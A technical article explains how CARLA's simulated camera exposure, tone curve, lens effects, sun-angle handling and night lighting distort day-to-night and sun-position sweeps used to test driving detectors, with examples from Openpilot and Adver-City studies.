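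The camera's shutter speed, ISO and aperture settings affect brightness only in manual mode. The camera starts in automatic mode, in which the engine sets the brightness and uses the aperture only to determine what is in focus. In this mode, a tester who doubles the ISO to imitate a night setting gets the same picture.

In automatic mode, the engine sorts the pixels of the frame by brightness, estimates an average and adjusts the exposure to bring that average to a middle grey. By default, it keeps the adjustment between bounds of 10 and 12. The older documentation gives no unit for these bounds, but the Unreal Engine 5 code labels the same two numbers as exposure values at ISO 100. With these defaults, the camera can therefore adapt by only two stops, a factor of four.

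The default *exposure compensation*, a correction added to the automatic exposure value, is +0.75 stops on Linux and 0 on Windows. The same script therefore produces images about 1.7 times brighter (2^0.75) on Linux. Laboratories comparing night results should check this setting before attributing a difference to their detectors.

### What exposure does to a day-to-night sweep

A sunlit road at EV 15 is ten stops, or 1,024 times, brighter than a lit street at EV 5. The exposure mode determines how much of this difference appears in the detector's input.

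With manual exposure at the default 8.6, the full difference in scene brightness carries through to the image. The sunlit road is 6.4 stops (about 84 times) too bright, and the frame is almost entirely white. The street at night is 3.6 stops (about 12 times) too dark. The sweep would show the detector finding nothing at noon and performing poorly at night, but both results would be due more to the exposure than to the detector.

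These figures assume a sun of realistic strength, but not every version has one. According to the comments in the Unreal Engine 5 code, its skies were originally saved with suns of about 15 lux. An exposure that suits real daylight would make such a scene far too dark. A tester can avoid this by adding a card to the scene that reflects 18 percent of the light falling on it, then adjusting the exposure until the card appears mid-grey in the image.

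With automatic exposure, the camera compensates for two of the ten stops, and the other eight remain in the image. On these figures, the sunlit road is three stops too bright at the upper bound and the street is five stops too dark at the lower bound. The daylight error is probably smaller in practice. According to a comment in the newer code, raising the upper bound past 13 makes no measurable difference, so CARLA's brightest scenes apparently need no more than about EV 13. The night error is more serious, because many real cameras would lengthen the exposure or amplify the signal at the point where CARLA's camera stops adapting.

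Widening the automatic exposure bounds, for example to between 2 and 15, makes night frames much brighter but also too clean, because the engine brightens the picture without amplifying sensor noise. Testing with manual exposure at one fixed value measures how the detector responds to a loss of light. Automatic exposure with wide bounds is closer to how a whole camera system behaves, except that it lacks the noise. A careful tester would run both and report the settings.

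Automatic exposure also makes paired frames harder to compare, because the content of the picture affects its brightness. If a white truck enters the view, the camera darkens everything else, including the pedestrian next to it. The visibility check that compares a frame with and without a car therefore needs manual exposure. Otherwise, removing the car can shift the exposure slightly, so the two images differ even when the car itself wasn't visible.

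### The tone curve and the 8-bit file

The rendered scene still covers a much wider range of brightness than an image file can hold, so a *tone curve* compresses that range. The middle of the curve is nearly straight, the lower end (the *toe*) darkens the shadows, and the upper end (the *shoulder*) flattens the highlights so they approach white gradually. CARLA has a setting for each part, with defaults of 0.88 for the slope, 0.55 for the toe and 0.26 for the shoulder.

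The camera then applies a gamma of 2.2, which gives dark tones a larger share of the available values, and rounds each colour channel to an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Ignoring the tone curve, a surface with relative brightness *v* between 0 and 1 gets the pixel value 255 × *v*^(1/2.2), so an 18 percent grey card comes out at about 117.

This rounding can hide a pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian's dark jacket reflects 4 percent of the light and the asphalt behind it reflects 10 percent. In a well-exposed frame, the jacket has a value of 59 and the asphalt 90. If the frame is five stops too dark, the values are 12 and 19. The jacket still reflects 60 percent less light than the road, but the gap has shrunk from about 30 levels to about 6, and the toe of the tone curve will probably shrink it further. Saving the frames as JPEG can remove some of the remaining difference, so a lossless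 format is safer for night scenes.

The simulated camera stores any brightness above its white level as 255. A white van in front of an overexposed sky can therefore lose its outline completely, and later adjustments to the image can't recover it.

The detector can also receive the color channels in the wrong order. CARLA delivers four bytes per pixel, in the order blue, green, red and transparency, while many detectors expect red first. If the tester forgets to swap red and blue, red cars look blue and warm sunset light looks cold. The detector may still work well enough at noon that nobody notices the mistake.

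### Bloom, flare and grain

In a real camera, some light from a bright source scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture. CARLA imitates this with image effects. *Bloom* blurs the brightest parts of the rendered frame and adds the blur back as a glow, with a default strength of 0.675. *Lens flare*, with a default strength of 0.1, adds the coloured patches that reflections between lens elements produce. The camera also darkens the corners, adds some grain and blurs objects that are out of focus. The default focus distance is 10 metres, so distant objects can look slightly blurred.

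The engine calculates bloom and flare from the rendered image, so a sun just outside the frame adds no glow. In a real camera, it can wash out half the image. The glow strength of 0.675 is also a matter of taste and is not based on any particular lens.

Testers can find out whether a failure depends on these effects by setting bloom and flare to 0 and rendering the same scene again. If the detector now finds the car, the glow caused the miss, and testers can then check whether the real camera produces a similar glow. CARLA has a master switch for all the effects, but it is a poor choice for this test because it also turns off automatic exposure, which may change the brightness of the whole picture.

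### How a car's camera differs

*Dynamic range* is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light a camera can record in one frame. Many automotive cameras extend it by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. If a camera takes three exposures, each one-sixteenth as long as the one before, the merged image covers a range 256 times wider than a single exposure, or eight extra stops. The camera maker's own processing then brightens dark regions and darkens bright ones separately before the detector receives the image.

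CARLA's camera applies one exposure and one tone curve to the whole frame. When a car is about to leave a tunnel, the correct exposure might be EV 6 for the walls and EV 15 for the sunlit road outside. If the dark walls fill most of the frame, the automatic exposure drops to its lower bound of EV 10. The road is then overexposed by five stops and turns white, along with any vehicle on it. A camera that merges several exposures would probably keep that vehicle visible, so the detector's miss in the simulator would probably not occur in a real car with such a camera.

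Simulated night images hide detector failures when they lack realistic noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects *n* electrons on average varies by about √*n*. By day, asphalt might give a pixel 10,000 electrons and a dark jacket 4,000. The difference is 6,000, and the asphalt's random variation is about 100. At night, the same surfaces might give 10 and 4. With 3 electrons of noise from the electronics, the asphalt's variation is √(10 + 9), or about 4.4, which is nearly as large as the difference of 6. A detector using a real camera has to find the jacket in that noise, while in the simulated image the jacket has a faint but noise-free edge. CARLA's grain effect doesn't replace this noise, because none of the camera's documented settings ties the grain to the amount of light.

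| Property | CARLA's default camera | Typical automotive camera | Likely effect on a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic range | One exposure, 8 bits per channel | Several exposures merged | Invents misses beside very bright or very dark areas |
| Noise | Light grain | Grows relative to the signal in the dark | Hides misses at night |
| Motion blur | Fixed strength, separate from the shutter time | Grows with longer exposures | Hides misses of moving objects at night |
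| White balance | Fixed at 6,500 kelvin | Adapts to the light | Leaves colour casts that a real camera would correct |
| Scattered light | Only from sources in the frame | Also from sources just outside it | Hides misses when the sun is near the edge of the view |

Merging exposures can also cause faults, such as double images of fast-moving objects, which CARLA's camera doesn't reproduce either. Simulators that model the sensor physically can make simulated images somewhat closer to real ones.

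### Waiting for the light to settle

After a change of weather, the camera image takes time to adjust, in both lines of CARLA partly because Unreal Engine's automatic exposure changes gradually. By default, it adapts at 3 stops per second from dark to bright and 1 stop per second from bright to dark. Crossing the two-stop range therefore takes at least 2 seconds after a jump to night and about 0.7 seconds after a jump to day, or roughly 40 and 13 frames at 20 frames per second. A frame saved too early can be up to four times too dark after a jump to night and up to four times too bright after a jump to day, so a sweep from noon to midnight can give different scores from one that runs the other way.

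Lumen adds a longer delay in the Unreal Engine 5 line. To save time, it stores the indirect light and updates it over many frames, starting close to the camera. According to a comment in the code, the city in Town 10 stayed lit as if by day for 24 seconds after a jump from day to night. The nearest street darkened first and the distant façades last. The exposure was fixed, so the delay came from the stored light alone. A night frame taken after ten seconds would combine a dark foreground with a daylit background, and distant pedestrians would be much easier to detect than they should be.

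The current code shortens the delay to about 6 seconds by forcing Lumen and the sky light to update fully for 8 seconds of simulated time, but only if the sun's altitude has changed by more than 5 degrees or the cloudiness by more than 30 between two weather commands. A sweep that lowers the sun in steps of exactly 5 degrees therefore never triggers this update. Changing only the azimuth doesn't trigger it either, even if the sun moves to the opposite side of the street, so façades that were in the sun may keep reflecting light they no longer receive. Changing the sun's altitude by well over 5 degrees and then restoring it in a separate command should trigger the full update.

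A worse fault is a sky that doesn't change at all. CARLA's *AWeather Class Reference* explains that the Unreal Engine 5 sky updates on its own only when the engine constructs it. Unless the code passes each new setting to the sky, the sun, fog and atmosphere stay as they were in the saved map, whatever weather the tester requests. The current code does this. If it didn't, a sweep of 243 combinations would test nearly the same picture 243 times, and the detector's steady scores would look like robustness.

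Sometimes only part of the weather updates. According to another comment in the weather code, rain and wetness silently stopped updating after a developer renamed a variable, while the sun, clouds and fog kept updating. A check that covers only the sun would have missed this.

These faults suggest a procedure for any sweep:

1. Create the camera before the first measurement and keep it. In an earlier form of the newer code, each new camera made the whole sky refresh, with a visible jump in the clouds.
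2. Hold the vehicles and pedestrians still while the light settles, or put them back afterwards. Otherwise they move during the wait and the frames no longer form pairs.
3. Measure the settling time once, with manual exposure and the largest jump in the sweep. Record the mean brightness of every frame until it stops changing, and do the same for the distant part of the view, which settles last and covers few pixels. Lumen updates frame by frame, so the 24 and 6 seconds may not apply at a different frame rate.
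4. After every change, wait at least that long and discard the frames. If the final sweep uses automatic exposure, add its own adaptation time.
5. Check that the picture has changed. Mean brightness is enough for a jump from noon to night, but it has to come from frames with manual exposure, because the automatic mode can cancel a fourfold change. For azimuth or rain, which may barely affect the mean, compare the frames pixel by pixel.
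6. Render the first setting again at the end. If its frames differ from the originals by more than two ordinary repeats do, some light from earlier settings has carried over.

At 20 frames per second, a 24-second wait takes 480 frames, so waiting before each of 243 combinations would mean discarding about 117,000 frames. Vassilev and colleagues' grid contains only 27 lighting conditions, the combinations of sun position and cloud. If the tester runs all nine combinations of rain and fog under one lighting condition before moving to the next, only 27 of the changes need the full wait, which discards about 13,000 frames. The changes of rain and fog in between still need a shorter wait, since rain also alters the sky light.

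## Sun angle, glare and shadows

When the sun moves in a fixed scene, direct sunlight may enter the lens, the sides of objects that face the camera gain or lose light, and shadows move across the road. A low sun ahead of the car has all of these effects at once, so further tests are needed to identify the cause of a missed detection under a low sun.

### Glare, backlight and cast shadows

In *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal*, Qian, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute *veiling glare* to stray light that scatters off imperfect lens surfaces and coatings. This light brightens dark and light areas of the picture alike, which reduces the contrast between them. Suppose the road has a luminance of 870 candelas per square metre and the shaded back of a dark car has 80, making the car 91 percent darker than the road. If the lens adds a veil of 3,000 to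 both, the values become 3,870 and 3,080, and the car is only 20 percent darker.

Flare covers less of the image than a veil does. *PaniCar* (2025) lists manufacturing flaws and tiny scratches from everyday use among the causes of flare, so two cameras of the same model may flare differently. *FlareX* (2025) shows photographs in which flare hid bicycles and motorcycles from a detector, which found them after software removed the flare. In another photograph, flare made the detector label bicycles as motorcycles. These few selected photographs show that flare can cause misses, but not how often.

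*A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare* (2018) uses a rule of thumb for human drivers. It predicts glare when the sun is within 25 degrees of the driving direction horizontally, within 25 degrees of the road's slope vertically, and not behind a building or tree. In a sweep that evenly covers all azimuths and altitudes from 0 to 90 degrees, only about 4 percent of sun positions meet both angle limits. A camera's limits depend on its lens and may well be different. Glare can also be indirect. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) points out that sunlight reflected from a wet road can overexpose the surface and hide the lane markings.

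Backlight is a separate problem that would exist even with a perfect lens. With a sun of 100,000 lux, 10 degrees high and directly behind the camera, the back of the car in front receives about 98,500 lux of direct sunlight plus perhaps 5,000 lux from the sky. With the sun ahead, it receives only the skylight. A real sun this low is weaker, so the real difference is smaller. Whether backlight hides an object depends on the object's colour. A black car becomes a dark silhouette against the bright road and may be easier to see than with the sun behind the camera. The luminance of a pale coat that reflects 40 percent of the light drops to about 640 candelas per square metre, close to the road's 870, so a pedestrian wearing it partly blends into the road.

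Shadows add edges that do not match the shape of any object. In the previous section's example, sunlit asphalt is eight times brighter than shaded asphalt, so the shadow's edge is as strong as the edge between asphalt and paint that reflects 80 percent of the light. A shadow across a car can split it into bright and dark parts, and a shadow beside a car can merge with it. Cao and Ramezani also note that objects in shadow lose contrast.

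A simulator lets testers separate these effects, provided they fix the exposure first.

| Effect | Where the sun is when it is worst | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | In the camera's view or just outside it | Set bloom and flare to 0 and render again |
| Backlight | Low and ahead | Turn off shadows and lens effects, then compare with the sun behind the camera |
| Cast shadows | Low, from any direction | Turn off shadow casting and leave the sun where it is |

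### Openpilot on the rollers

Joe Beck, Shean Huff and Subhadeep Chakraborty of the University of Tennessee ran the sun sweep of Openpilot in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*. Openpilot steers, accelerates and brakes a real car, normally using a windscreen camera and the car's radar. Beck and colleagues switched off the radar and used a laptop to feed images from CARLA, instead of the camera, straight into Openpilot's neural network. The network outputs the path the car should take and an estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead.

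They ran the tests with three different arrangements for the car:

- **Rollers.** A 2019 Toyota RAV4 stood on a dynamometer, a machine with rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Openpilot controlled the real brakes, accelerator and steering. A program read the wheel speeds and steering angle and moved a virtual copy of the car through CARLA to match.
- **Simulated car.** CARLA's own physics model took the place of the Toyota.
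- **Fixed path.** CARLA moved the camera along a recorded path. Openpilot estimated distances from the images but had no control over the motion.

In the main test, a stationary vehicle stood 125 metres ahead of the car. The car accelerated to 30 miles per hour, and the run ended when it stopped or hit the vehicle. Beck and colleagues ran the test on a clear evening, at night with headlights, in heavy rain with light fog, and with the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, directly over the stationary vehicle. Each condition had five runs with a black Tesla sedan and five with an ambulance. Five more ambulance runs at noon brought the total to 45.

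They scored the network by its *detection ratio*, the average over all frames of

estimated distance / true distance

When the ratio of estimated to true distance is 1, the estimates are correct on average. At 1.3, a vehicle 30 metres away appears to be 39 metres away, and the car brakes late. *Time to collision* is the distance to the vehicle divided by the car's speed, and the lowest value during a run was used to score the outcome. A car moving at 30 miles per hour with 20 metres left has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

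On the rollers, the two scores had a correlation of -0.89 over the 45 runs, so the more the network overestimated the distance, the closer the car came to a crash. Beck and colleagues then replayed recorded paths under each condition and found a correlation of -0.9 between the average ratio from these fixed-path runs and the average outcome on the rollers. A tester can therefore get a fair idea of which conditions are dangerous without a car or a dynamometer, which made a large sun sweep practical.

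That second correlation was calculated from nine averages, one for each combination of lighting and vehicle. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of -0.9 with nine points runs from about -0.59 to -0.98. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between the vehicles, because the network overestimated the distance to the black sedan more consistently than the distance to the ambulance. It is less clear how well the ratio ranks lighting conditions for a single vehicle.

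The simulated car made late braking look safer than it was, because it responded to commands more aggressively than the real Toyota. Its runs gave little sign of danger, while many of the Toyota's runs on rollers ended in a collision or close to one. Both sets of runs used images from the same simulator, so the difference was in how the cars responded. The roller runs used a real car, but CARLA still generated the sunlight, shadows and glare.

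### What happened at 333 sun positions

Beck and colleagues made 333 runs for the sun sweep, all with the black sedan in clear weather. That number would fit nine sun altitudes at each of 37 azimuths, spaced roughly 10 degrees apart. They used the fixed-path method, in which every run replayed a path recorded on the rollers during a night run, so the camera passed through the same points each time.

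The detection ratio fell significantly when the sun was straight ahead, and no other direction seemed to have this effect. The network did much worse when the sun was behind the car and to the right, which Beck and colleagues attribute to shadows from roadside pillars. They call this sun angle a possible safety-critical edge case.

The sweep's results are the opposite of what most drivers would expect, since a low sun ahead blinds them and a sun behind them is usually welcome. The roller runs matched the sweep for the sun ahead, which produced the safest stops of all the conditions tested there for both the sedan and the ambulance. Beck and colleagues say they can't explain this without access to the network's internals.

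One possible explanation is the stationary vehicle's shadow. When the sun is 10 degrees high and directly ahead, a car's rear edge 1.1 metres above the ground casts a shadow about 6 metres long towards the camera. If the network mistakes the near end of the shadow for the bottom of the car, a car 30 metres away would appear to be 24 metres away, a ratio of 0.8. This explanation would also apply to the ambulance, whereas the silhouette effect should mainly help with a black car. Nobody has tested this, but turning off the vehicle's shadow and replaying the path would be an easy test.

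Lower ratios are also not always better. Below 1, the network judges the vehicle ahead to be closer than it is, which in this test only makes the car stop earlier. On a motorway, the same error could make the car brake hard for traffic that is still far away. The stopping test can't expose this problem because there is always a stationary vehicle to brake for. In a second test, where the car followed a moving vehicle at 30 miles per hour with a target gap of about 22 metres, low sun ahead made the Toyota stray further from both the lane centre and the target gap. Of the driving tested, glare made Openpilot safer only when stopping for a stationary vehicle.

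The pillar explanation is plausible, and the geometry gives it some support. A 5-metre pillar casts a shadow 8.7 metres long when the sun is at 30 degrees. If the sun is behind the car and 45 degrees to the right, the shadow reaches 6.1 metres to the left, enough to cross a 3.5-metre lane if the pillar stands within about 2.5 metres of it. The sun would light the back of the sedan about equally well from behind and to the left, so a failure that occurs only with the sun on one side suggests that something beside the road is responsible. But a curve in the road could also make the two sides differ.

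However, a sun ahead and to the right would also cast pillar shadows across the lane, and Beck and colleagues report the harm only for a sun at the right rear. Perhaps the shadows matter when they fall on the sedan itself. The back of the sedan is in sunlight only when the sun is behind the camera, so a pillar's shadow can break it up only then. A tester could settle the question by removing the pillars or turning off their shadows. Fremont and colleagues found the cause in their runway tests by turning off the aircraft's shadow. Beck and colleagues inferred the cause from the layout of the scene without running a separate test. They also never tried the right-rear sun on the rollers, so the danger is a prediction from the fixed-path runs.

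The study shows that the sun's position alone, with everything else in the scene fixed, can substantially change Openpilot's distance estimates. The evidence comes from one stretch of road, one black sedan, one recorded path and one version of the software. The right-rear failure might disappear on a road without pillars, or move to the other side on a road with trees on the left. A reported azimuth is therefore useless to other testers without a description of what stands beside the road, but they can reuse the idea of testing sun angles that cast roadside shadows onto the lane, even though human drivers find those angles comfortable.

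### What CARLA computes for a low sun

When the sun is near the horizon, how a CARLA scene looks depends heavily on a few lines of code. Comments in CARLA's weather code for Unreal Engine 5 describe several errors in how the simulator handled a low sun, along with their corrections. These errors can't explain the Openpilot results, which appeared in May 2024, seven months before the first CARLA release on that engine.

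The original brightness curve had almost no dusk. It cut the sun from 100,000 lux at an altitude of 1 degree to 5 lux at -0.5 degrees, a 20,000-fold drop (about 14 stops), and the light from the sky fell to zero over the same range. The real sun takes about nine minutes to sink those 1.5 degrees in Paris at the equinox, and the sky stays bright for much longer. A sweep with this curve would have shown the detector working at 1 degree and failing at -1 degree, and the tester might have reported a failure at sunset when the simulator had actually switched from day to night between the two frames.

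The current code spreads the fade over 11 degrees, from 1 degree above the horizon to 10 below. The sun dims by a little over one stop per degree, and slightly faster at the end. The developers chose -10 degrees over the astronomical limit of -18 because city nights look dark on camera well before the sun reaches -18. A sweep can therefore sample twilight as a continuous range in the newer version, but the shape of the fade is partly a judgement about appearance.

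Another error made the low sun too dim. Sunlight that strikes flat ground at a shallow angle spreads over a larger area, so the ground receives the sun's strength multiplied by the sine of its altitude. The renderer applies this factor automatically. An earlier version of the weather code also multiplied the strength of the sun itself by the sine, so the ground received the square:

| Sun altitude | Correct share of overhead light (sin) | With the sine counted twice (sin²) | Too dark by a factor of |
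|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 5.2% | 0.27% | 19 |
| 10° | 17.4% | 3.0% | 5.8 |
| 30° | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| 60° | 86.6% | 75% | 1.2 |

The figure for 3 degrees matches the 0.3 percent of midday light given in the code comment. The table leaves out absorption by the air, which the engine calculates separately. The error was in the sun, not the surfaces, so it dimmed sunlight on walls and vehicles by the same extra factor as on the ground. With a fixed exposure, low-sun frames would have been far too dark. With an adaptive exposure, the overall brightness might have looked right, but shadows would have been too weak because the sky's light had not dimmed along with the sun's. Depending on the camera settings, a detector could therefore have failed because the frames were too dark or passed because the shadows were too weak.

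The current code raises the sine to the power 0.01, so the factor is 0.97 at 3 degrees and has almost no effect. The factor's lower limit of 0.05 now applies only when the sun is exactly on the horizon, where the twilight fade overrides it and leaves the sun at about 42 percent of its overhead strength. The engine's atmosphere then dims and reddens that light, so a tester who needs to know how much reaches the street has to measure it in the scene, for example with the grey card described earlier.

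To keep the moon's halo small at night, the code reduces the scattering of light by haze as the sun sinks below 3 degrees. The scattering falls to about a third by 1 degree and to a tenth at the horizon. The sun shares this setting with the moon, so the direct glow around the sun also fades just above the horizon. In a sweep with 1-degree steps, glare in the sky may therefore weaken between 3 degrees and 0 because of this setting, which doesn't model real sunsets.

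The old multipliers for indirect light, described in the previous section, also made shadows too faint. Suppose a shaded patch of road gets 10,000 lux straight from the sky, 2,000 from sunlight that has bounced off walls and 1,000 from bounced skylight, while the sun adds 70,700 lux to the road beside it. With correct multipliers, the sunlit road is 6.4 times brighter than the shadow. With the old ones, it is 4.4 times brighter in Town 10 and 5.5 times brighter on the other maps. Striped shadows like those in the Openpilot study would therefore have been fainter in Town 10, and comparing it with another map would have mixed the effects of the roads with those of the lighting.

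A moving low sun could also make shadows flicker. The engine stores its shadow calculations and reuses them while the sun's direction stays the same. When the sun moved at every step and several cameras rendered each step, the engine sometimes used outdated parts of the stored calculations, which switched direct sunlight on or off for a single frame. This happened in 12 of 120 frames in a test in Town 15 with the sun between 1 and 5 degrees. The fix makes the engine recalculate the shadows while the sun is moving, and the same test then had no such frames.

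At 20 frames per second, 12 bad frames in 6 seconds are easy to overlook in a video. In the detector's output, they might look like unstable detection under a low sun. Holding the sun still at each setting of a sweep avoids this fault, which can affect a continuous simulated sunset. If a detector loses a car for exactly one frame, the tester should look at that frame before attributing the miss to the detector.

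### What simulated glare leaves out

Opinions differ on how well CARLA reproduces glare. In 2022, Cao and Ramezani wrote that its camera could simulate reflections, shadows and flare to a large extent. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, concluded that simulation can't give reliable results for a low sun near the camera's view. ("ODD" stands for operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated vehicle is supposed to work.)

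Skoglund and colleagues planned tests for a truck that reverses into a loading bay by itself while a fixed camera at the bay checks that nobody is standing behind it. Because the camera doesn't move, the sun positions that can cause glare lie in a known patch of sky. They rated CARLA as low fidelity when the sun is at or below 10 degrees and its azimuth is within 10 degrees of 126 degrees, and as medium fidelity for all other sun positions. Their program, which compares each test's requirements with what each test facility can provide, rejected CARLA for the glare test and accepted a physical rig with a scale-model truck.

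This is an engineering judgement. Skoglund and colleagues illustrate it with a CARLA image at a sun elevation of 6 degrees and a photograph from the rig at 9 degrees, but they don't compare detection scores. Their reasoning is sound, though. They note that sunlight from just outside the frame is often the worst, and CARLA doesn't render bloom or flare from sources outside the frame. For a moving car, the low-fidelity patch would turn with the road, so a tester would define it relative to the camera's heading.

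CARLA's camera leaves out three parts of real glare. The first is light scattering in the lens. The second comes from dust and smears on the windscreen, which glow in sunlight even when the sun is well outside the camera's view. The third is the sensor's response to extreme light. The sun is hundreds of thousands of times brighter than the road, and in a real sensor the overload can also affect neighbouring pixels, while CARLA's clipping affects only the overexposed ones.

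Simulated fog is a poor substitute for veiling glare, although this stray light looks rather like haze. Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, while lens glare affects both alike. When Qian and colleagues applied a haze-removal program to images with veiling glare, it left inconsistent artefacts. A program trained only to correct lens blur also failed when the images contained glare.

These omissions mostly affect conclusions about a sun in front of the car. A detector that passes a CARLA sweep with the sun ahead has handled backlight and a mild artificial glow, but it may still fail behind a dirty windscreen. Manufacturers also can't use a sweep to find the sun angle at which a particular camera becomes unreliable. The surprising Openpilot result can't be applied to real roads, because real veiling glare might have hidden the dark car and its shadow, either of which may have helped.

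Results about shadows are easier to trust than results about glare. A shadow's position depends only on geometry, which the simulator models correctly, and a sun behind the car puts little light into the lens. The shadow's strength still depends on the balance between sun and sky, so a tester should check that a failure persists when the shadow is somewhat lighter or darker. The right-rear failure is therefore more likely to exist outside CARLA than the safer stops in glare, even though it was never tested on the rollers.

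Good real images for checking simulated glare are scarce. *PaniCar* describes the effect of lens flare on detectors as underexplored, since most earlier work measured image quality. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) examined a dataset of traffic signs photographed in sun glare and found that the glare is mostly in the sky and not on the signs. High scores on such a dataset would be weak evidence that a detector can find a sign with the sun right behind it. Many of the images also contain several signs with only one labeled, so correct detections of the others would be counted as false.

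### Glare scenes in Adver-City

*Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024) is a CARLA dataset that includes glare as one of its weather conditions. It covers five stretches of road, each with light and heavy traffic, under eleven combinations of weather and time of day. This gives 110 scenes, with an average of 219 frames each. Glare occurs only by day, so only ten scenes include it. The dataset is intended for *collaborative perception*, in which vehicles and roadside sensors share what they detect. This might help with glare. In one example, the main car's front camera is badly affected, but the two roadside units face other directions and have a clear view.

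The cameras have a horizontal field of view of 100 degrees and record 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, so if they are level, the image extends to about 34 degrees above the horizon. When the sun is higher than that, it is out of the frame, and the bloom and flare that CARLA renders around it disappear too.

Karvat and Givigi ran YOLOv8, a widely used detector trained on everyday photographs, on the images from the main car's front camera. The daytime scores, out of 100, were:

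| Condition | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rain | 46.7 | 44.4 |
| Heavy rain | 42.1 | 41.8 |
| Fog | 48.6 | 41.4 |
| Heavy rain with fog | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| Glare | 38.7 | 38.9 |

Karvat and Givigi call glare the hardest daytime condition, and it does have the lowest average score. But it ties with foggy heavy rain in light traffic and is only 2 points lower in heavy traffic. They simulated each scene separately, and the vehicles and pedestrians behaved slightly differently each time, so the frames are not paired and a 2-point gap could come from the traffic. The gap of almost 10 points between glare and fog in light traffic is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison also has no clear-weather score for YOLOv8 on the same roads, so it ranks glare against other bad conditions without showing how much glare lowers the score.

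Karvat and Givigi also tested CoBEVT, a collaborative system that combines cameras with lidar. Its average precision was 58.30 with a required overlap of 0.3, 52.44 at 0.5 and 38.90 at 0.7. These scores are weak evidence about glare because they cover all the weather conditions together, and lidar can compensate when glare degrades the camera images. Karvat and Givigi compared their images with real ones to judge the dataset's realism, but only for rain.

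The same low sun could produce both YOLOv8's low scores and Openpilot's safe stops, because the tests measured different things. YOLOv8 had to find every labelled object, including small and distant ones that a glow or a loss of contrast can easily hide. Openpilot only had to estimate the distance to one large vehicle directly ahead, and an error in the right direction counted in its favour. A tester could check this explanation by running both systems on the same frames and scoring each on whether it detected the vehicle ahead.

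## Night, street lamps and headlights

Daylight reaches the whole street, but after sunset the light comes from street lamps, headlights and windows, each of which lights only what is near it. One source may light a pedestrian while another lights the road behind them, so the contrast between the two changes from place to place.

Suppose street lamps give the road behind a pedestrian a luminance of 0.5 candelas per square metre, and the pedestrian's coat reflects 10 percent of the light that reaches it. Headlights that send 20,000 candelas towards the coat deliver 20,000/*d*² lux at a distance of *d* metres. At 20 metres, the coat has a luminance of about 1.6 and looks bright against the road. At 60 metres, its luminance is about 0.18 and it looks dark. At about 36 metres, the coat matches the road and the pedestrian almost disappears. A detector could therefore find the pedestrian at 20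 and 60 metres but miss them near 36 metres.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception*, attribute poor detection on dark highways to motion blur, underexposure and noise in real camera images. Traffic on these highways often exceeds 100 kilometres per hour, and at that speed a car moves 93 centimetres during an exposure of 1/30 second. A car crossing the view 50 metres from a camera with a 90-degree field of view would smear over about 18 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. CARLA's default camera does not increase blur or noise as the scene gets darker, so a simulated night mainly tests the loss of light.

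### How CARLA makes night

In CARLA's current weather code for Unreal Engine 5, night falls in stages:

| Sun altitude | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10° | The moon starts to fade in |
| 1° | The sun starts its twilight fade |
| 0.8° | Street lamps switch on |
| 0° | The moon reaches full strength and the code starts raising the sky light |
| -6° | The sun stops lighting surfaces directly, though the sky still glows |
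| -10° | The sun has faded out and the sky light reaches its night setting |
| -12° | The stars appear |
| Below -20° | The moon climbs as the sun sinks |

CARLA's street lamps respond only to the sun's altitude, so they stay off during a dark storm at noon unless a script switches them on. Many real street lamps have light sensors and would come on. In a sweep with 1-degree steps, CARLA's lamps come on between 1 degree and 0, the same step in which the sun loses more than half its strength. A change in detection there could come from the lamps or the weaker sunlight.

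The moon is always full and opposite the sun. The code keeps it at least 20 degrees above the horizon so it acts as a fill light during dusk. Its disc is 2 degrees wide, compared with 0.52 degrees for the real moon. Near the centre of a 1,920-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree field of view, that is about 34 pixels instead of 9. If a detector reports a traffic light in an otherwise empty part of the sky, the moon may be the cause.

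The sky light is set to 10 at night and 1 on a clear day. This setting multiplies the brightness of the sky that the engine has captured, and the night sky is so dark that the sky light is still far dimmer than by day. The night sky light keeps surfaces that no lamp reaches from turning completely black.

### When the lamps decide the result

Several of these lights didn't work in earlier versions of the Unreal Engine 5 code. The moon had a setting that stopped it from lighting anything. Many street lamps and headlights were marked inactive, a setting that only the newer engine applies, so they gave no light at any brightness. According to CARLA's class reference, measurements also showed that the street lamps never received the signal that night had fallen. The current code sends it by a different route. In another fault, described in CARLA's lamp code, only 1 of 133 automatically placed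 lamps registered with the system that controls them.

A tester who lowered the sun in such a version could have got an almost black street and recorded that the detector "fails at night".

Some fixes then overcorrected and made the night too bright. One moon setting gave 200 lux, although a real full moon gives 0.1 to 0.3. According to the weather code, this setting lit a street ten times more brightly than the street lamps did. At that level, moonlight fills in the dark gaps between lamps, so a detector could pass a "night" test with lighting closer to that of a dimly lit room.

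The lamps had a similar problem. An earlier calibration set each lamp in CARLA to 1 million lumens (the unit of total light output) to compensate for a camera exposure set for daylight. A real LED street lamp produces 10,000 to 25,000 lumens. The current code converts the lamps' stored values of 12 to 20 into 12,000 to 20,000 lumens.

Dimming the simulated street lamps to realistic levels can make a pedestrian harder to distinguish from the road in the camera image. By default, CARLA's automatic exposure stops adapting at an exposure value of 10, where a surface needs about 128 candelas per square metre to look mid-grey. A road under real street lamps has only 0.5 to 2. If the road is at 1 candela per square metre and a pedestrian's jacket reflects 60 percent less light than the road, their pixel values are about 13 for the road and 8 for the jacket, ignoring the tone curve. With lamps 50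 times brighter, the values would be 76 and 50. Correcting the lamps therefore shrinks the difference from 26 levels to 5, unless the tester also widens the exposure range.

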